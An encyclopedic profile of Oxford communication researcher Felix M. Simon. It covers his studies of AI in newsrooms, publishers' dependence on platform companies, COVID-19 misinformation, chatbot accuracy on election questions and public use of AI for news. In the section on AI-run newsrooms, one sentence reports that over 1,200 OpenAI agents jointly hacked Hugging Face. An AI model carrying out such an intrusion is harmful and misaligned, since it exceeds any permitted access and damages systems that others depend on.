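# Felix M. Simon: career and research on AI, news and misinformation

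## Education, posts and collaborators

Felix M. Simon is a communication researcher at the University of Oxford who studies how news organisations use artificial intelligence (AI), how the public uses it to find information, and whether it makes misinformation worse. He has worked on AI and news since 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His main post is Research Fellow in AI, Information and News at the university's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism.

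Much of his recent work concerns generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce new text, images, audio or video on request. Chatbots of this kind run on large language models, which are AI models trained on very large amounts of text. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive, and disinformation is misinformation that is meant to deceive. Two other terms recur in Simon's writing. The public arena is the shared, mediated space where people and institutions exchange information and argue about common concerns, and where attention is limited. Platform companies are large technology companies, such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whose services and infrastructure publishers depend on.

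People who argue about AI cite Simon both as a sceptic about the threat of AI misinformation and as a critic of the technology industry's hold over journalism. In 2023 he and two cognitive scientists argued that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation were overblown, which made him a standard reference for anyone sceptical of the alarm over deepfakes and elections. His criticism of the industry draws on interviews with well over a hundred people who work in news, and he is more worried than many about who owns the AI. By his own account on his Corpus Christi College page, his work has been cited by research in *Nature* and *Science* and by the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the risks of advanced AI that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain.

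### From Frankfurt to Oxford

Simon earned a BA with distinction in Film and Media Studies and English Studies at Goethe University Frankfurt. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, supported his pre-doctoral studies through its journalism programme.

He apparently arrived in Oxford in 2016. Balliol College's *Student wins award for study on artificial intelligence in journalism* (2023) has that year after his name, which is how Oxford colleges usually show when a member joined. He first took an MSc in Social Science of the Internet at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), a university department that studies the social effects of digital technology.

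Simon worked as a journalist during his degrees and between them. As a master's student he wrote for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and the online edition of *Die Welt*, according to his author page at the European Journalism Observatory, a network that publishes journalism research for practitioners. By then he was already an assistant at the Reuters Institute. An automatically generated profile, me.sh's *Felix M. Simon*, also lists freelance writing for the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* and a period as London correspondent for the Luxembourg outlet Reporter.lu. After his master's he worked in London as a journalist, editor and researcher. The Oxford Internet Institute also lists the BBC and Olympic Broadcasting Services, which produces the television coverage of the Olympic Games, among his past employers. In April 2019, the year he began studying AI as an academic, the Observatory's Polish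 edition published his article on the revival of AI.

### The doctorate and two posts beside it

Simon returned to the OII for a DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD. He belonged to "Publication beyond Print", a doctoral centre funded by the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. His first supervisor was Gina Neff, a sociologist who studies how new technologies change work and now directs the Minderoo Centre for Technology & Democracy at Cambridge. Ralph Schroeder, who has written on the public arena, and Ekaterina Hertog, who studies how digital technology changes private life, then took over jointly.

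Simon's thesis, *AI, news, and the transformation of the public arena* (Simon, 2024), is about how AI may alter gatekeeping, the process by which news organisations select, shape and distribute information so that it becomes news. Such a change would alter what news people see and, through that, the public arena. Oxford awarded him the degree with distinction.

Besides the Leverhulme money, Simon won two fellowships that the OII gives with the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, a German charity. He also received smaller grants from the Tow Center at Columbia University, Balliol's Interdisciplinary Institute and the Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance. The Minderoo-Oxford fund and Oxford's humanities research centre paid for "AI in the News", a project he led from March 2021. It looked at the tension between news organisations and the technology sector, and tried to start a conversation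 about it between academics and industry leaders. He wrote up its findings and recommendations with Luisa Fernanda Isaza-Ibarra.

Two other posts overlapped with the doctorate. The first was the research assistantship at the Reuters Institute, which he had either held since his time as a master's student or returned to. In this job he co-wrote reports on subjects from innovation in the media to misinformation about COVID-19. The institute is part of Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations and gets its core funding from the Thomson Reuters Foundation. It studies the news industry and its audiences, most visibly in the annual *Digital News Report*, a survey of how people in many countries get their news. It also runs programmes for working journalists and for news executives, each of which drew more than 200 people a year by 2024, as the institute reported when its director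 left.

From 2021 to 2024 he was also a Knight News Innovation Fellow at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a centre at Columbia University's journalism school that studies how digital technology changes journalism. The fellowship supported his research on AI in newsrooms and led to a long Tow Center report, *Artificial Intelligence in the News*, published on 6 February 2024. The report drew on the same interviews as his doctoral work.

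### Present posts

The Reuters Institute fellowship followed within months. The OII still described him as a doctoral student on 7 February 2024, in *Artificial Intelligence and the News Industry*, a notice that accompanied Simon (2024). The Online News Association, a professional body for digital journalists, calls him "Dr" and a Research Fellow in its profile *Felix M. Simon*, last edited on 20 June 2024. The me.sh profile gives May 2024 as the start date. That page is machine-made and a poor authority by itself, but its date falls between those of the two better sources, so May 2024 is the most likely start.

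In 2024 he was Research Fellow in AI and Digital News. His title has since changed to Research Fellow in AI, Information and News, which fits his broader work. He studies news organisations less exclusively than he did as a doctoral student and spends more time on the public, including how people use chatbots and what they expect of AI in journalism. The 2026 version of the University of Oxford's page *Dr Felix M. Simon* adds AI safety to his interests, specifically how advanced AI systems affect the way people get information, including about politics.

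As of late 2026, besides his main Oxford position, he is a Research Associate at the OII, his old department, and a Junior Research Fellow in Politics at Corpus Christi College. Oxford's junior research fellowships are fixed-term college posts for early-career scholars. He probably took up the fellowship last of the three, since an older version of the University of Oxford page, with articles from 2024, lists the other two posts but not this one. Outside Oxford, he is a Faculty Associate of the Public Tech Media Lab, a research group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and remains affiliated with the Tow Center.

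Other biographies of Simon differ. The Tow Center's *Felix M. Simon* still describes him as a doctoral student. Several pages from 2024 or earlier list an affiliation with the Center for Information, Technology, and Public Life at the University of North Carolina. That affiliation has probably lapsed, since it is missing from two more recent pages, his Corpus Christi biography and the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Felix M. Simon*.

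### Altay, Mercier and Nielsen

Three co-authors matter most for the positions Simon has taken.

Sacha Altay, who now also uses the surname Yesilaltay, is an experimental psychologist. He studies why some false beliefs spread widely even though people are fairly good at resisting misinformation, and he tests ways to correct them. He did his doctorate in cognitive science at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris from 2018 to 2021, was a postdoctoral researcher at the Reuters Institute from 2021 to 2023, and has worked at the University of Zurich since. He has written two pieces with Simon, both listed in his *Curriculum Vitae*: "Misinformation Reloaded?" (2023), an article in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, and "Don't Panic (Yet)" (2025), an essay on AI and elections for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia.

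Hugo Mercier was the third author of the 2023 article, to which all three contributed equally. He is a cognitive scientist and a research director at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and works at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris. He and the anthropologist Dan Sperber developed the theory that human reason evolved for social purposes, above all to justify oneself and argue with others. His other main subject is epistemic vigilance, the ability to judge information by its source and content. He has concluded from experiments and from research in history, anthropology and political science that people are much harder to influence than most of us believe, which is the theme of his book *Not Born Yesterday*. That conclusion predates ChatGPT but bears on whether large numbers of AI-made falsehoods would change many minds.

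Rasmus Kleis Nielsen has a background in media and politics research. According to his website, he has a PhD from Columbia, was director of research at the Reuters Institute from 2015 and ran the whole institute from 2018 to 2024. In October 2024 he became a professor of communication at the University of Copenhagen. He remains a Senior Research Associate in Oxford and still works on the *Digital News Report* and a project about AI and the future of news. His book *The Power of Platforms*, written with Sarah Anne Ganter, is about the relationship between publishers and technology companies, which Simon also studies. He and Simon have written together on COVID-19 misinformation and, with the Reuters Institute researcher Richard Fletcher, produced the *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, a study of public opinion on AI in journalism and society.

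Simon, Altay, Mercier and Nielsen know one another well. Mercier supervised Altay's doctorate, and Altay then went to work at the institute that Nielsen ran, where Simon was a research assistant. Their agreement that the public is hard to fool is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached that view separately, although their methods differ, and psychological experiments and audience surveys can go wrong in different ways.

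### Public role and advisory work

Simon still writes for general readers. He has a monthly column for the Japanese media group Nikkei. In September 2024 he wrote there about licensing deals between AI companies and news publishers, and counted at least 26 publishers that had made such deals since the start of the year. That year he also wrote articles for the *Financial Times* and *MIT Technology Review* arguing that the panic over AI in the 2024 elections was out of proportion to what had happened. He has given evidence to inquiries of both houses of the UK Parliament, to the press regulator IMPRESS and to the United Nations.

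In May 2023, the German public broadcaster SWR gave Simon, then a doctoral student, its Hans Bausch Media Prize, an annual award worth 5,000 euros that it presents with the University of Tübingen's Institute for Media Studies. He won for "Uneasy Bedfellows?", a 2022 article in *Digital Journalism*. In it, he warned that AI, though useful, could make the media even more dependent on platform companies, and that publishers could gradually lose some of their autonomy as they adopted systems whose workings they could not inspect. A follow-up, "Escape Me If You Can" (2023), won the journal's award for the outstanding article of the year.

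Some of his advisory work has been for the kind of company he studies. In his OII disclosures, he lists unpaid consultations with the BBC, *The Guardian*, *The Daily Telegraph*, the Associated Press and Meta, among others. He received an honorarium for sitting on a committee on AI and local news at Partnership on AI, a non-profit with philanthropic and corporate funding, and another for taking part in a 2023 YouTube expert survey. Earlier, as a research assistant, he worked on projects supported by the Google News Initiative and the Facebook Journalism Innovation Project.

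That list is partly out of date, and his advisory work has since widened. In mid-2024 his biographies described him as an adviser to media organisations. By 2026 the University of Oxford described his clients as "media organisations, tech companies and other businesses", without naming them or mentioning fees. The payments he has itemised look minor, and a platform company would be unlikely to commission his prize-winning articles. However, his argument that fears of AI misinformation are overblown is convenient for AI developers. Nothing in his disclosures suggests that money shaped it, but outsiders cannot rule out a conflict of interest in his later work without knowing who his newer clients are.

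## Doctoral research on AI in news organisations

Simon concluded from his doctoral research that AI gives news organisations new ways to do what they already had to do, which is find information, turn it into news, reach an audience and make money. He calls this "retooling", a word he takes from Andreas Jungherr and colleagues, who used it for the effect of digital media on politics. He also concluded that AI moves power towards managers inside news organisations and technology companies outside them.

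Simon began with the argument about technology companies. In *Uneasy Bedfellows* (2022), he made it mostly from theory and admitted that his evidence was patchy. He was already interviewing news workers by then, and nearly all the evidence in his later writing on the subject comes from those interviews.

### The interviews

For the 2024 Tow Center report, Simon interviewed 134 news workers and 36 outside experts. "News worker" is his term for anyone who works for a news organisation, including data scientists and product managers. He gives the number of organisations as 35 but lists 34, including the BBC, *The New York Times*, *Der Spiegel* and Reuters. *Rationalisation of the news* (Simon, 2025), an article in *New Media & Society*, draws on 143 interviews with news workers at 34 organisations in the same three countries, the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. He did 121 of them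 between June 2021 and December 2022. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he interviewed 22 more people between January 2023 and January 2024.

"Escape Me If You Can", his 2023 article on dependence, also uses 121 interviews with news workers, apparently the same ones. The publications therefore share most of their evidence, so their agreement does not independently confirm the findings.

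Simon identified 45 leading publishers that already used AI. He contacted people there whose jobs involved AI (purposive sampling), then followed recommendations to others (snowball sampling). Of the 312 people he approached, 143 agreed to talk. This method is good for finding people who know how the technology works in practice, but it leaves out publishers that had decided against AI and probably favours staff with a professional stake in its success.

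The interviews lasted 75 minutes on average, and Simon used the same question guide in both waves. He then labelled passages in the transcripts by theme, drawing some themes from his theory and others from what interviewees told him. Where he could, he compared their accounts with company documents and trade reports. He continued interviewing past saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new themes.

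Simon acknowledges that the study covers only three rich countries and no local or regional outlets, and he does not claim that its findings generalise to any wider population. The Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya has found examples of AI use in news in 142 countries, according to the Reuters Institute's *This journalist built a database tracking thousands of cases of AI adoption*, but her database cannot show whether AI affects newsrooms in the same way in all of them.

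### Where AI enters the news

To work out where AI matters, Simon divides gatekeeping into the five stages that David Domingo and colleagues set out in 2008:

1. Access and observation. Journalists come across information. One American publisher uses language-processing software to look for stories in digital sources, and analyses data on emissions and extreme weather.
2. Selection and filtering. They decide what to pursue. A British investigative reporter uses fuzzy matching, which finds entries that are similar but not identical, to search large sets of documents for corruption and tax evasion.
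3. Processing and editing. They turn the material into a story. AI systems draft and summarise text, suggest headlines and adapt copy to the house style.
4. Distribution. The publisher puts the story in front of people. AI systems recommend articles to individual readers and decide when to ask them for money.
5. Interpretation. Readers comment on the news and argue about it. Several publishers moderate these comments with Perspective, a Google tool that detects abusive language. Simon himself counts moderation as part of distribution.

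Until late 2022, most of these publishers used AI more heavily on the business side than in reporting. It fitted easily into the audience analysis they were already doing. Generative AI and ready-made cloud services then made it much easier for journalists without technical training to use. Even so, the uses that interviewees valued most were mundane. Transcription came up in almost every conversation. One German editor used to spend three or four hours typing up an hour-long interview and now needs about 15 minutes. (Simon's main text in the Tow Center report gives the saving as 9 per cent. His footnote has the right figure, about 94.)

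### Efficiency, optimisation and effectiveness

Simon distinguishes these three words, which people in the industry use almost interchangeably. Efficiency means reaching an objective with as little effort as possible, as in the transcription example. Optimisation means finding the best way to do something within given limits. Effectiveness is the degree to which an organisation achieves its goals. AI can increase it by letting staff do things they could not do before, such as finding a story in a dataset too large for anyone to read.

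Paywalls are Simon's clearest example of optimisation. A publisher that gives away fewer articles may sell more subscriptions, but it loses visitors and the advertising income they bring. A dynamic paywall uses data such as the time of a visit, the device and the reader's history to predict how likely they are to subscribe, and sets the number of free articles accordingly.

In practice the categories overlap. The editorial technology team at one American organisation trained a neural network to find laws hidden inside congressional bills, which reporters could do only slowly by hand. Simon classifies this as efficiency, but the system found so many laws that a reporter had to start covering them, which nobody had done before.

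Company earnings stories illustrate how his ideas fit together. Listed companies publish their results regularly and in a fairly predictable form, and routine stories about them differ mainly in their numbers. A senior editor who joined a news agency in 2014 told Simon that the agency had recently begun to automate such stories with basic software that turns data into text. Another outlet has since built a largely automatic system that uses machine learning to extract the main points from financial statements.

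Readers still want to know quickly how the company did, so the purpose has not changed. Simon calls this retooling because only the means are new. The software mainly makes the agency more efficient, though it also makes it more effective if the agency can now cover companies for which it never had the staff. The 2014 software hardly counts as AI under Simon's own definition, which centres on machines that learn. Including such cases fits his view that AI continues a long history of automation, but it also makes continuity easier to find.

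### Rationalisation and the role of managers

Simon calls the overall effect rationalisation, a term he takes from the German sociologist Max Weber. It is the process by which calculation, rules and technical knowledge replace tradition, emotion or personal judgement in areas of life. It pushes news organisations towards efficiency, predictability and calculability. For example, experienced editors rely less on their own feel for a good headline and more on software that tests several versions on readers and keeps the one that does best.

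Weber distinguished instrumental rationality, the efficient pursuit of a goal, from value rationality, which concerns whether an action is right in itself. Simon thinks AI strengthens instrumental rationality and may crowd out value rationality, because clicks are easier to count than public interest. He calls the result both an "iron cage", Weber's metaphor, and an "exoskeleton", since the systems that constrain news workers also let them do things they could not do before.

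He sees some resistance to this in newsrooms' own rules on AI. With Kim Björn Becker and Christopher Crum, he compared the AI policies of 52 news organisations in a study published in 2025. Simon cites the study as evidence that publishers adopt such policies partly because some effects of AI conflict with journalistic norms.

Managers decide what happens to the time that AI saves. The editor whose outlet automated its financial reporting said that journalists could spend more time on context, such as a scandal involving a chief executive. But a British editor assured staff who feared for their jobs that there was plenty more journalism for them to do. Simon compares this to the Jevons paradox, in which people who learn to use a resource more efficiently end up consuming more of it. The hours saved might go into deeper reporting or into rewriting more stories.

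Some managers also indirectly conceded that AI could replace certain jobs in the medium to long term. Simon shows convincingly that executives make these decisions, but they also did so before AI, and it is less clear from his interviews whether the technology has given managers more power.

### Why publishers depend on technology companies

Publishers already relied on platform companies to reach readers through search and social media. In *Uneasy Bedfellows*, Simon argued that AI would extend these companies' control from the distribution of news to its production. He borrowed the media scholar Efrat Nechushtai's idea of "infrastructure capture", in which news organisations cannot operate sustainably without the resources of companies they are supposed to scrutinise.

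In "Escape Me If You Can", he then tested the argument and found that all 33 publishers in the study relied on platform companies for AI in some way. Some used finished products, such as Amazon's transcription service or Google's image recognition. Others built their own tools but ran them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

Cost was the main reason for not building AI in-house. A British developer said that a few people working on a tool for a year could cost a publisher hundreds of thousands of pounds, while Google might charge a fraction of that for an equivalent. Publishers also lacked the data. A German data journalist who needed software to recognise objects in photographs said it takes about a million labelled pictures to train a system to recognise a palm tree. Hiring was difficult too. In a 2020 industry survey that Simon cites, only 24 per cent of news executives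 were confident of attracting and keeping technology staff. Many interviewees added that building AI was not a news organisation's job.

A publisher that rents cloud services gradually becomes locked in to its provider. It moves its data there and builds its tools around the provider's services. It may then train a model on its own material, and when Simon wrote in 2022 there was no standard way to export what such a model had learned. Switching providers then means rebuilding much of the system, which one British data manager compared to moving an entire factory while production continues. Publishers also have few alternatives, since three companies dominate cloud computing.

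A publisher in this position loses some of its autonomy, by which Simon means its freedom to act according to its own priorities without outside control. The supplier sets the price and terms of use, and can withdraw the product or change it without asking. Several large American news organisations used interactive graphics from a company called Graphiq until Amazon bought it in 2017 and ended the service for newsrooms.

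Individual journalists lose some control too. A data journalist who sends pictures to a Google system does not know how Google trained it or what it tends to miss, and what it misses could change the story. The supplier may also learn from its customers. *The New York Times* gave Google's Jigsaw unit anonymised reader comments as part of its deal to use Perspective.

About a quarter of the interviewees in the 2023 article were not worried. They saw AI as a utility, and one executive said that his company could replace Amazon's synthetic voice with Google's or Microsoft's whenever it liked. Simon had himself raised a similar objection in 2022, that newspapers also depend on electricity companies and internet providers, and nobody thinks that these control the news. He answered that this holds only while the providers follow the rules, and that governments in countries such as Iran and Belarus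 have used internet shutdowns against the press.

The optimists seem right about synthetic voices but wrong about the systems that hold a publisher's data. The bigger gap in Simon's argument is that he documents dependence thoroughly but reports no case in which a technology company used it to influence coverage. He calls the idea that dependence softens criticism of these companies a hypothesis. The Graphiq case suggests a more ordinary risk, that a supplier may lose interest in its news customers.

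Later events have supported his warnings about distribution. In the Tow Center report, a German manager said about two-thirds of the outlet's online audience came from search, nearly all of it through Google, and feared what would happen if Google answered questions itself. According to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), publishers now face falling traffic and advertising revenue while AI companies use their content to answer users' questions. The licensing terms the two sides are now agreeing may also be hard to change later.

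### How far the evidence goes

Simon's figures for the effects of AI come from interviews with people who work with it. They said dynamic paywalls produced 2 to 10 per cent more conversions, mostly new subscriptions, than an untargeted approach. They also reported that AI recommendations got 10 to 30 per cent more clicks than recommendations chosen by human editors. Simon could not check either range, but he reasons that the effects are probably real because people at different organisations gave similar numbers.

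That inference is weaker than it looks, because Simon finds that publishers watch and copy one another and that staff move between them. Similar numbers might therefore reflect similar results, or just what everyone heard at the same conferences. Publishers' continued spending on these systems is more solid evidence, though hype and fear of falling behind also drove that spending. Simon makes no claim about the size of the effects, and he notes that AI can even reduce efficiency when its output is laborious to check.

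A more serious problem is that about 85 per cent of the interviews in the 2025 article date from 2021 and 2022, when few news workers had any experience of generative AI. The later interviews help, but 22 people at a time of rapid change are limited evidence. As a result, some of the reassurance in the Tow Center report is now out of date. For example, one British interviewee complained that checking an AI summary could take longer than writing one, and a senior editor argued that journalism's job is to find what is not yet on the internet, which AI could not do.

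The retooling thesis has held up better, partly because it is hard to refute. If a news organisation's ends are to gather information, publish it, reach people and earn money, almost any change other than closing down counts as a change of means rather than ends.

### Newsrooms run by AI agents

Some outlets now leave most of the work to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Kahn (2026) puts the number of these outlets at about 30 worldwide, based on Gorchinskaya's database. For her feature *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, which the Reuters Institute published in October, Kahn interviewed five people behind such projects.

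RuntimeWire, an American outlet founded by the technologist Ryan Merket in May 2026, broke the news that more than 1,200 OpenAI agents had worked together to hack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had disclosed this at a security conference where RuntimeWire had nobody present. Merket noticed the disclosure in a live transcript and gave it to his system, which checked it against other records. The first version appeared about six minutes later, three hours before *Wired* had the story. Merket decided the story was newsworthy, and his name is on every article.

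At the Italian outlet Redazione Zero, two agents, one using Anthropic's models and the other OpenAI's, gather news independently each morning. The system chooses and writes the stories, and separate AI verifiers can block publication. The publisher, software developer Emilio Salmeri, wrote the rules, which ban crime and court reporting, but he does not select, review or approve anything before it appears.

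Other outlets involve people more closely. *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes Moj Kraj, a Croatian site that covers more than 124 localities. An AI system drafted this summary of Kahn's feature, and Abu-Fadel edited it. Moj Kraj's software scores about 100 drafts a day on qualities such as neutrality, and only 20 to 30 pass. At *Journal Métro* in Montreal, the editor-in-chief is the only human employee and checks every draft.

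"Retooling" still fits these outlets in the narrow sense that they gather and publish news, but the term is no longer very informative. Simon also argued that AI at established publishers mostly helps news workers and does not replace them, though he added "for now". At Redazione Zero, no human makes decisions about individual stories before publication. Salmeri sets the rules beforehand and decides on corrections afterwards.

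Rationalisation describes this much better. Moj Kraj turns neutrality into a score with a pass mark. Redazione Zero's ban on crime reporting is a value judgement, but Salmeri made it once, in advance, and wrote it down as a rule for machines to apply. The power shift looks a little different from the one Simon described, because the people in charge are often technologists who started their own outlets, not managers at existing ones. The dependence on suppliers is familiar. Redazione Zero uses two, which reduces its exposure to either, but it could not publish in its present form without such companies.

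These outlets are small, and several cover local news, which Simon's study left out. Tucson Daily Brief, in Arizona, does not yet make a profit. Redazione Zero has published four corrections, but Kahn did not audit the accuracy of any of the outlets, so the low number could mean careful work or few complaints. The outlets do not refute what Simon found at large publishers in 2021 and 2022.

Large publishers are changing too. In the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, 20 media managers explain how they are redesigning their workflows as human oversight comes under pressure. The data journalist Jacopo Ottaviani writes in *From prompts to loops* that AI is now part of every stage of his projects and he feels more like a conductor than a builder. Three in four publishers in a Reuters Institute survey expect AI agents to have a large impact on journalism, Aspen Digital reports,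 and unions at *The New York Times*, ProPublica and McClatchy have raised formal concerns about AI.

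## Research with Rasmus Kleis Nielsen on misinformation and public use of AI

Simon has also studied the information that reaches the public and how people use it, mostly with Nielsen. They began in 2020 with false claims about COVID-19, before most people had access to generative AI, and later studied chatbots. Their work suggests that AI is spreading very fast but that few people use it for news.

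### COVID-19 misinformation

Simon, Nielsen, J. Scott Brennen and Philip Howard examined 225 false or misleading claims for the Reuters Institute's *Types, sources, and claims of COVID-19 misinformation*, published in April 2020. They found no deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI), although these were already a common worry when the pandemic began.

The claims came from fact-checks collected by First Draft, an organisation working on misinformation. The researchers kept the 1,253 English-language articles from January to March 2020 and drew 18 per cent at random. They replaced duplicates and any claims that fact-checkers had rated true.

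Two coders then sorted the claims using a scheme adapted from Claire Wardle of First Draft. The scheme mainly distinguishes fabricated content, which is entirely made up, from reconfigured content, which twists existing and often true information or puts it in a false context. Both coders classified the same tenth of the sample to check their agreement. They mostly agreed on the type of misinformation (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

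They classified 59 per cent of the claims as reconfigured and 38 per cent as fabricated. One post showed untouched vegan food on an otherwise empty supermarket shelf, supposedly during coronavirus panic buying. The photograph was real, but it came from Texas in 2017, before Hurricane Harvey. People who altered images or video used simple tools. For example, someone edited bananas into a news segment to suggest that they prevent or cure COVID-19.

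Claims from politicians, celebrities and other prominent people made up only 20 per cent of the total but drew 69 per cent of the likes, comments and shares. The exact share of engagement is uncertain because the team found figures for just 145 of the 225 claims, and a few very popular posts can dominate such totals. Still, a false claim's reach seems to have depended much more on who spread it than on how sophisticated it was.

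In *Beyond (Mis)Representation*, Brennen, Simon and Nielsen (2021) looked more closely at the 96 items in the sample that had images or video. Just over half used the visuals as evidence for the false claim. About 35 per cent used genuine visuals with a false description, while only ten items used manipulated ones. These items come from the original sample, so the article explains the first finding but does not independently confirm it.

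Both studies depend on what fact-checkers chose to examine, and fact-checkers see little of what circulates in private groups and messaging apps. They would also have missed any fake that fooled them. The absence of deepfakes in early 2020 is weak evidence about the present, when anyone can make a realistic image in seconds. The finding that people could mislead others without such tools is more durable.

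### Chatbots and elections

By 2024 the worry had shifted to chatbots, which might misinform voters without anyone intending it. For *How Generative AI Chatbots Responded to Questions and Fact-checks* (2024), Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen put 100 questions to each of three chatbots in the two weeks before the UK general election of 4 July. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, Google's Gemini, and Perplexity, which searches the web and cites its sources. Forty-five questions were about voting procedures and basic facts, 48 about claims that fact-checkers had already examined, and seven about party policy.

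ChatGPT got 78 questions right, 13 partly right and eight wrong, and did not answer one. Perplexity got 83 right, four partly right and 13 wrong. Gemini answered only ten, probably because Google had restricted its output on elections, and two of those answers were wrong.

Some of the clearest errors were about candidates and party leaders. ChatGPT named Humza Yousaf as leader of the Scottish National Party, although he had resigned in May. When the researchers asked Perplexity who was standing in the new Welsh constituency of Blaenau Gwent and Rhymney, it gave one correct name and several wrong ones.

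These rates depend on how strictly the coder marked the answers. Simon coded all 300 responses after he and his co-authors compared their judgements on a fifth of them. He accepted an answer as correct if its main point was right, even if it contained a smaller error. He marked the answer about Yousaf as wrong, but the researchers acknowledge that a more lenient coder might have called it partly correct because it also named three leaders accurately.

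All three systems are now long out of date. More recent tests, from before the US midterm elections of November 2026, had mixed results. For *AI and Elections* (2026), researchers at States United, an American organisation that works on elections, asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search common questions about voting. They found factual errors in 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9 per cent of Google's in autumn 2025, but none in January and February 2026.

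That improvement is real but smaller than it sounds. The second round covered only three states, compared with six in the first. From early February, Google also often answered election questions with just a list of links, which left little room for error. ChatGPT's answers were accurate but often incomplete. When asked who was running for governor, it left out declared candidates 88.9 per cent of the time. It mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4 per cent of its responses.

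A larger group of systems did worse in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of an NPR story, researchers for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products and found that 13.9 per cent of answers about the logistics of voting were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or out of date on one voting question in three and OpenAI's ChatGPT on one in ten. Both companies disputed parts of the findings. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage, gives an error rate of only 5.1 per cent for all the voter questions in the same study.

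Other tests produced much higher figures. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 per cent of four chatbots' answers about elections. The *Washington Post* looked at 3,000 chatbot-written voter guides. According to Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, the chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48 per cent of the time, and when they did name a district, they named the wrong one 22 per cent of the time.

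These numbers don't establish a trend, because Forum AI counted an answer as faulty if it contained any factual error, whereas Simon forgave small ones, and matching an address to a district is much harder than giving the date of an election. But in both 2024 and 2026, chatbots struggled with details that are local or change during a campaign, such as who is standing.

An error rate also doesn't measure what people believe after using a chatbot. In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, measured those beliefs. Researchers asked 2,858 people in the UK how much they agreed with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice reform and vaccines. The participants then researched two of these topics, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated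 the claims again.

Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost the same amount in both groups. This held even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive. The institute concluded that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated.

This is better evidence on that question than any of the accuracy tests, because the researchers assigned people to a chatbot or a search engine and measured what they learned. However, they used only a few models, in short sessions in one country. They also tested knowledge of political issues, where one wrong sentence among many right ones may do little harm, while a wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting.

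### The 2025 survey

How much this matters depends partly on how many people use chatbots and what for. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) contains the most detailed figures from Simon's own work. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people online in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) between 5 June and 15 July 2025. The survey repeats one that Fletcher and Nielsen ran in the same countries in 2024, so the two can be compared. The National Center for AI in Society in Denmark funded the report.

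The share of people who used a generative AI system at least weekly rose from 18 to 34 per cent in a year, and the share who had ever used one rose from 40 to 61 per cent. ChatGPT was the most widely used, with 22 per cent using it weekly. The researchers estimate that generative AI use is growing about three times as fast as internet use did in these countries around the turn of the century. That comparison slightly favours AI, since early internet users often had to buy a computer and a connection, while most people can open ChatGPT on a phone they already own. Growth was also uneven, with weekly use in the US rising only from 31 to 36 per cent.

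Getting information became the most common purpose, with weekly use rising from 11 to 24 per cent and overtaking the creation of text, images and other media, at 21 per cent. Weekly use for news also doubled, but only from 3 to 6 per cent, and nearly all of that growth came from Japan and Argentina. In the other four countries, people used AI more for other purposes but hardly more for news. Simon and his co-authors compare this to the dog that didn't bark, but say news use may grow more strongly in the coming years.

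Only 29 per cent of respondents said they trusted ChatGPT, the most trusted of these systems, and trust in ChatGPT was lower than trust in the news in every country except Argentina. Trust was low partly because many respondents had no opinion. Half of those who had seen AI-generated answers in a search engine trusted them, although many said they checked such answers on subjects like health and politics.

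The survey also has discouraging results for the AI-run outlets described in the previous section. Only 12 per cent of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. The figure was 21 per cent for AI with some human oversight, 43 per cent for a human with some help from AI, and 62 per cent for news made entirely by a human. Comfort also depended on the task:

| Use of AI by journalists | Comfortable |
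|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar | 55% |
| Translation | 53% |
| Writing headlines | 41% |
| Rewriting an article for different readers | 30% |
| Creating a realistic image when no photograph exists | 26% |
| Creating an artificial presenter or author | 19% |

Respondents expected AI to make news cheaper to produce and more up to date, but less transparent and less trustworthy. Only a third thought that journalists always or often check what AI produces before publishing it. Few people know what happens in a newsroom, so these answers partly reflect their opinion of journalists. Among those who strongly trusted the news, 57 per cent thought journalists regularly made these checks, against 19 per cent of those who strongly distrusted it.

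### Use for news in 2026

*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 per cent in 2025 to 10 per cent in 2026. Only 1 per cent of people call AI their main source of news. The report covers dozens of countries, so its figures are not directly comparable with the 3 and 6 per cent from the six-country survey, but both surveys show fast growth from a low level.

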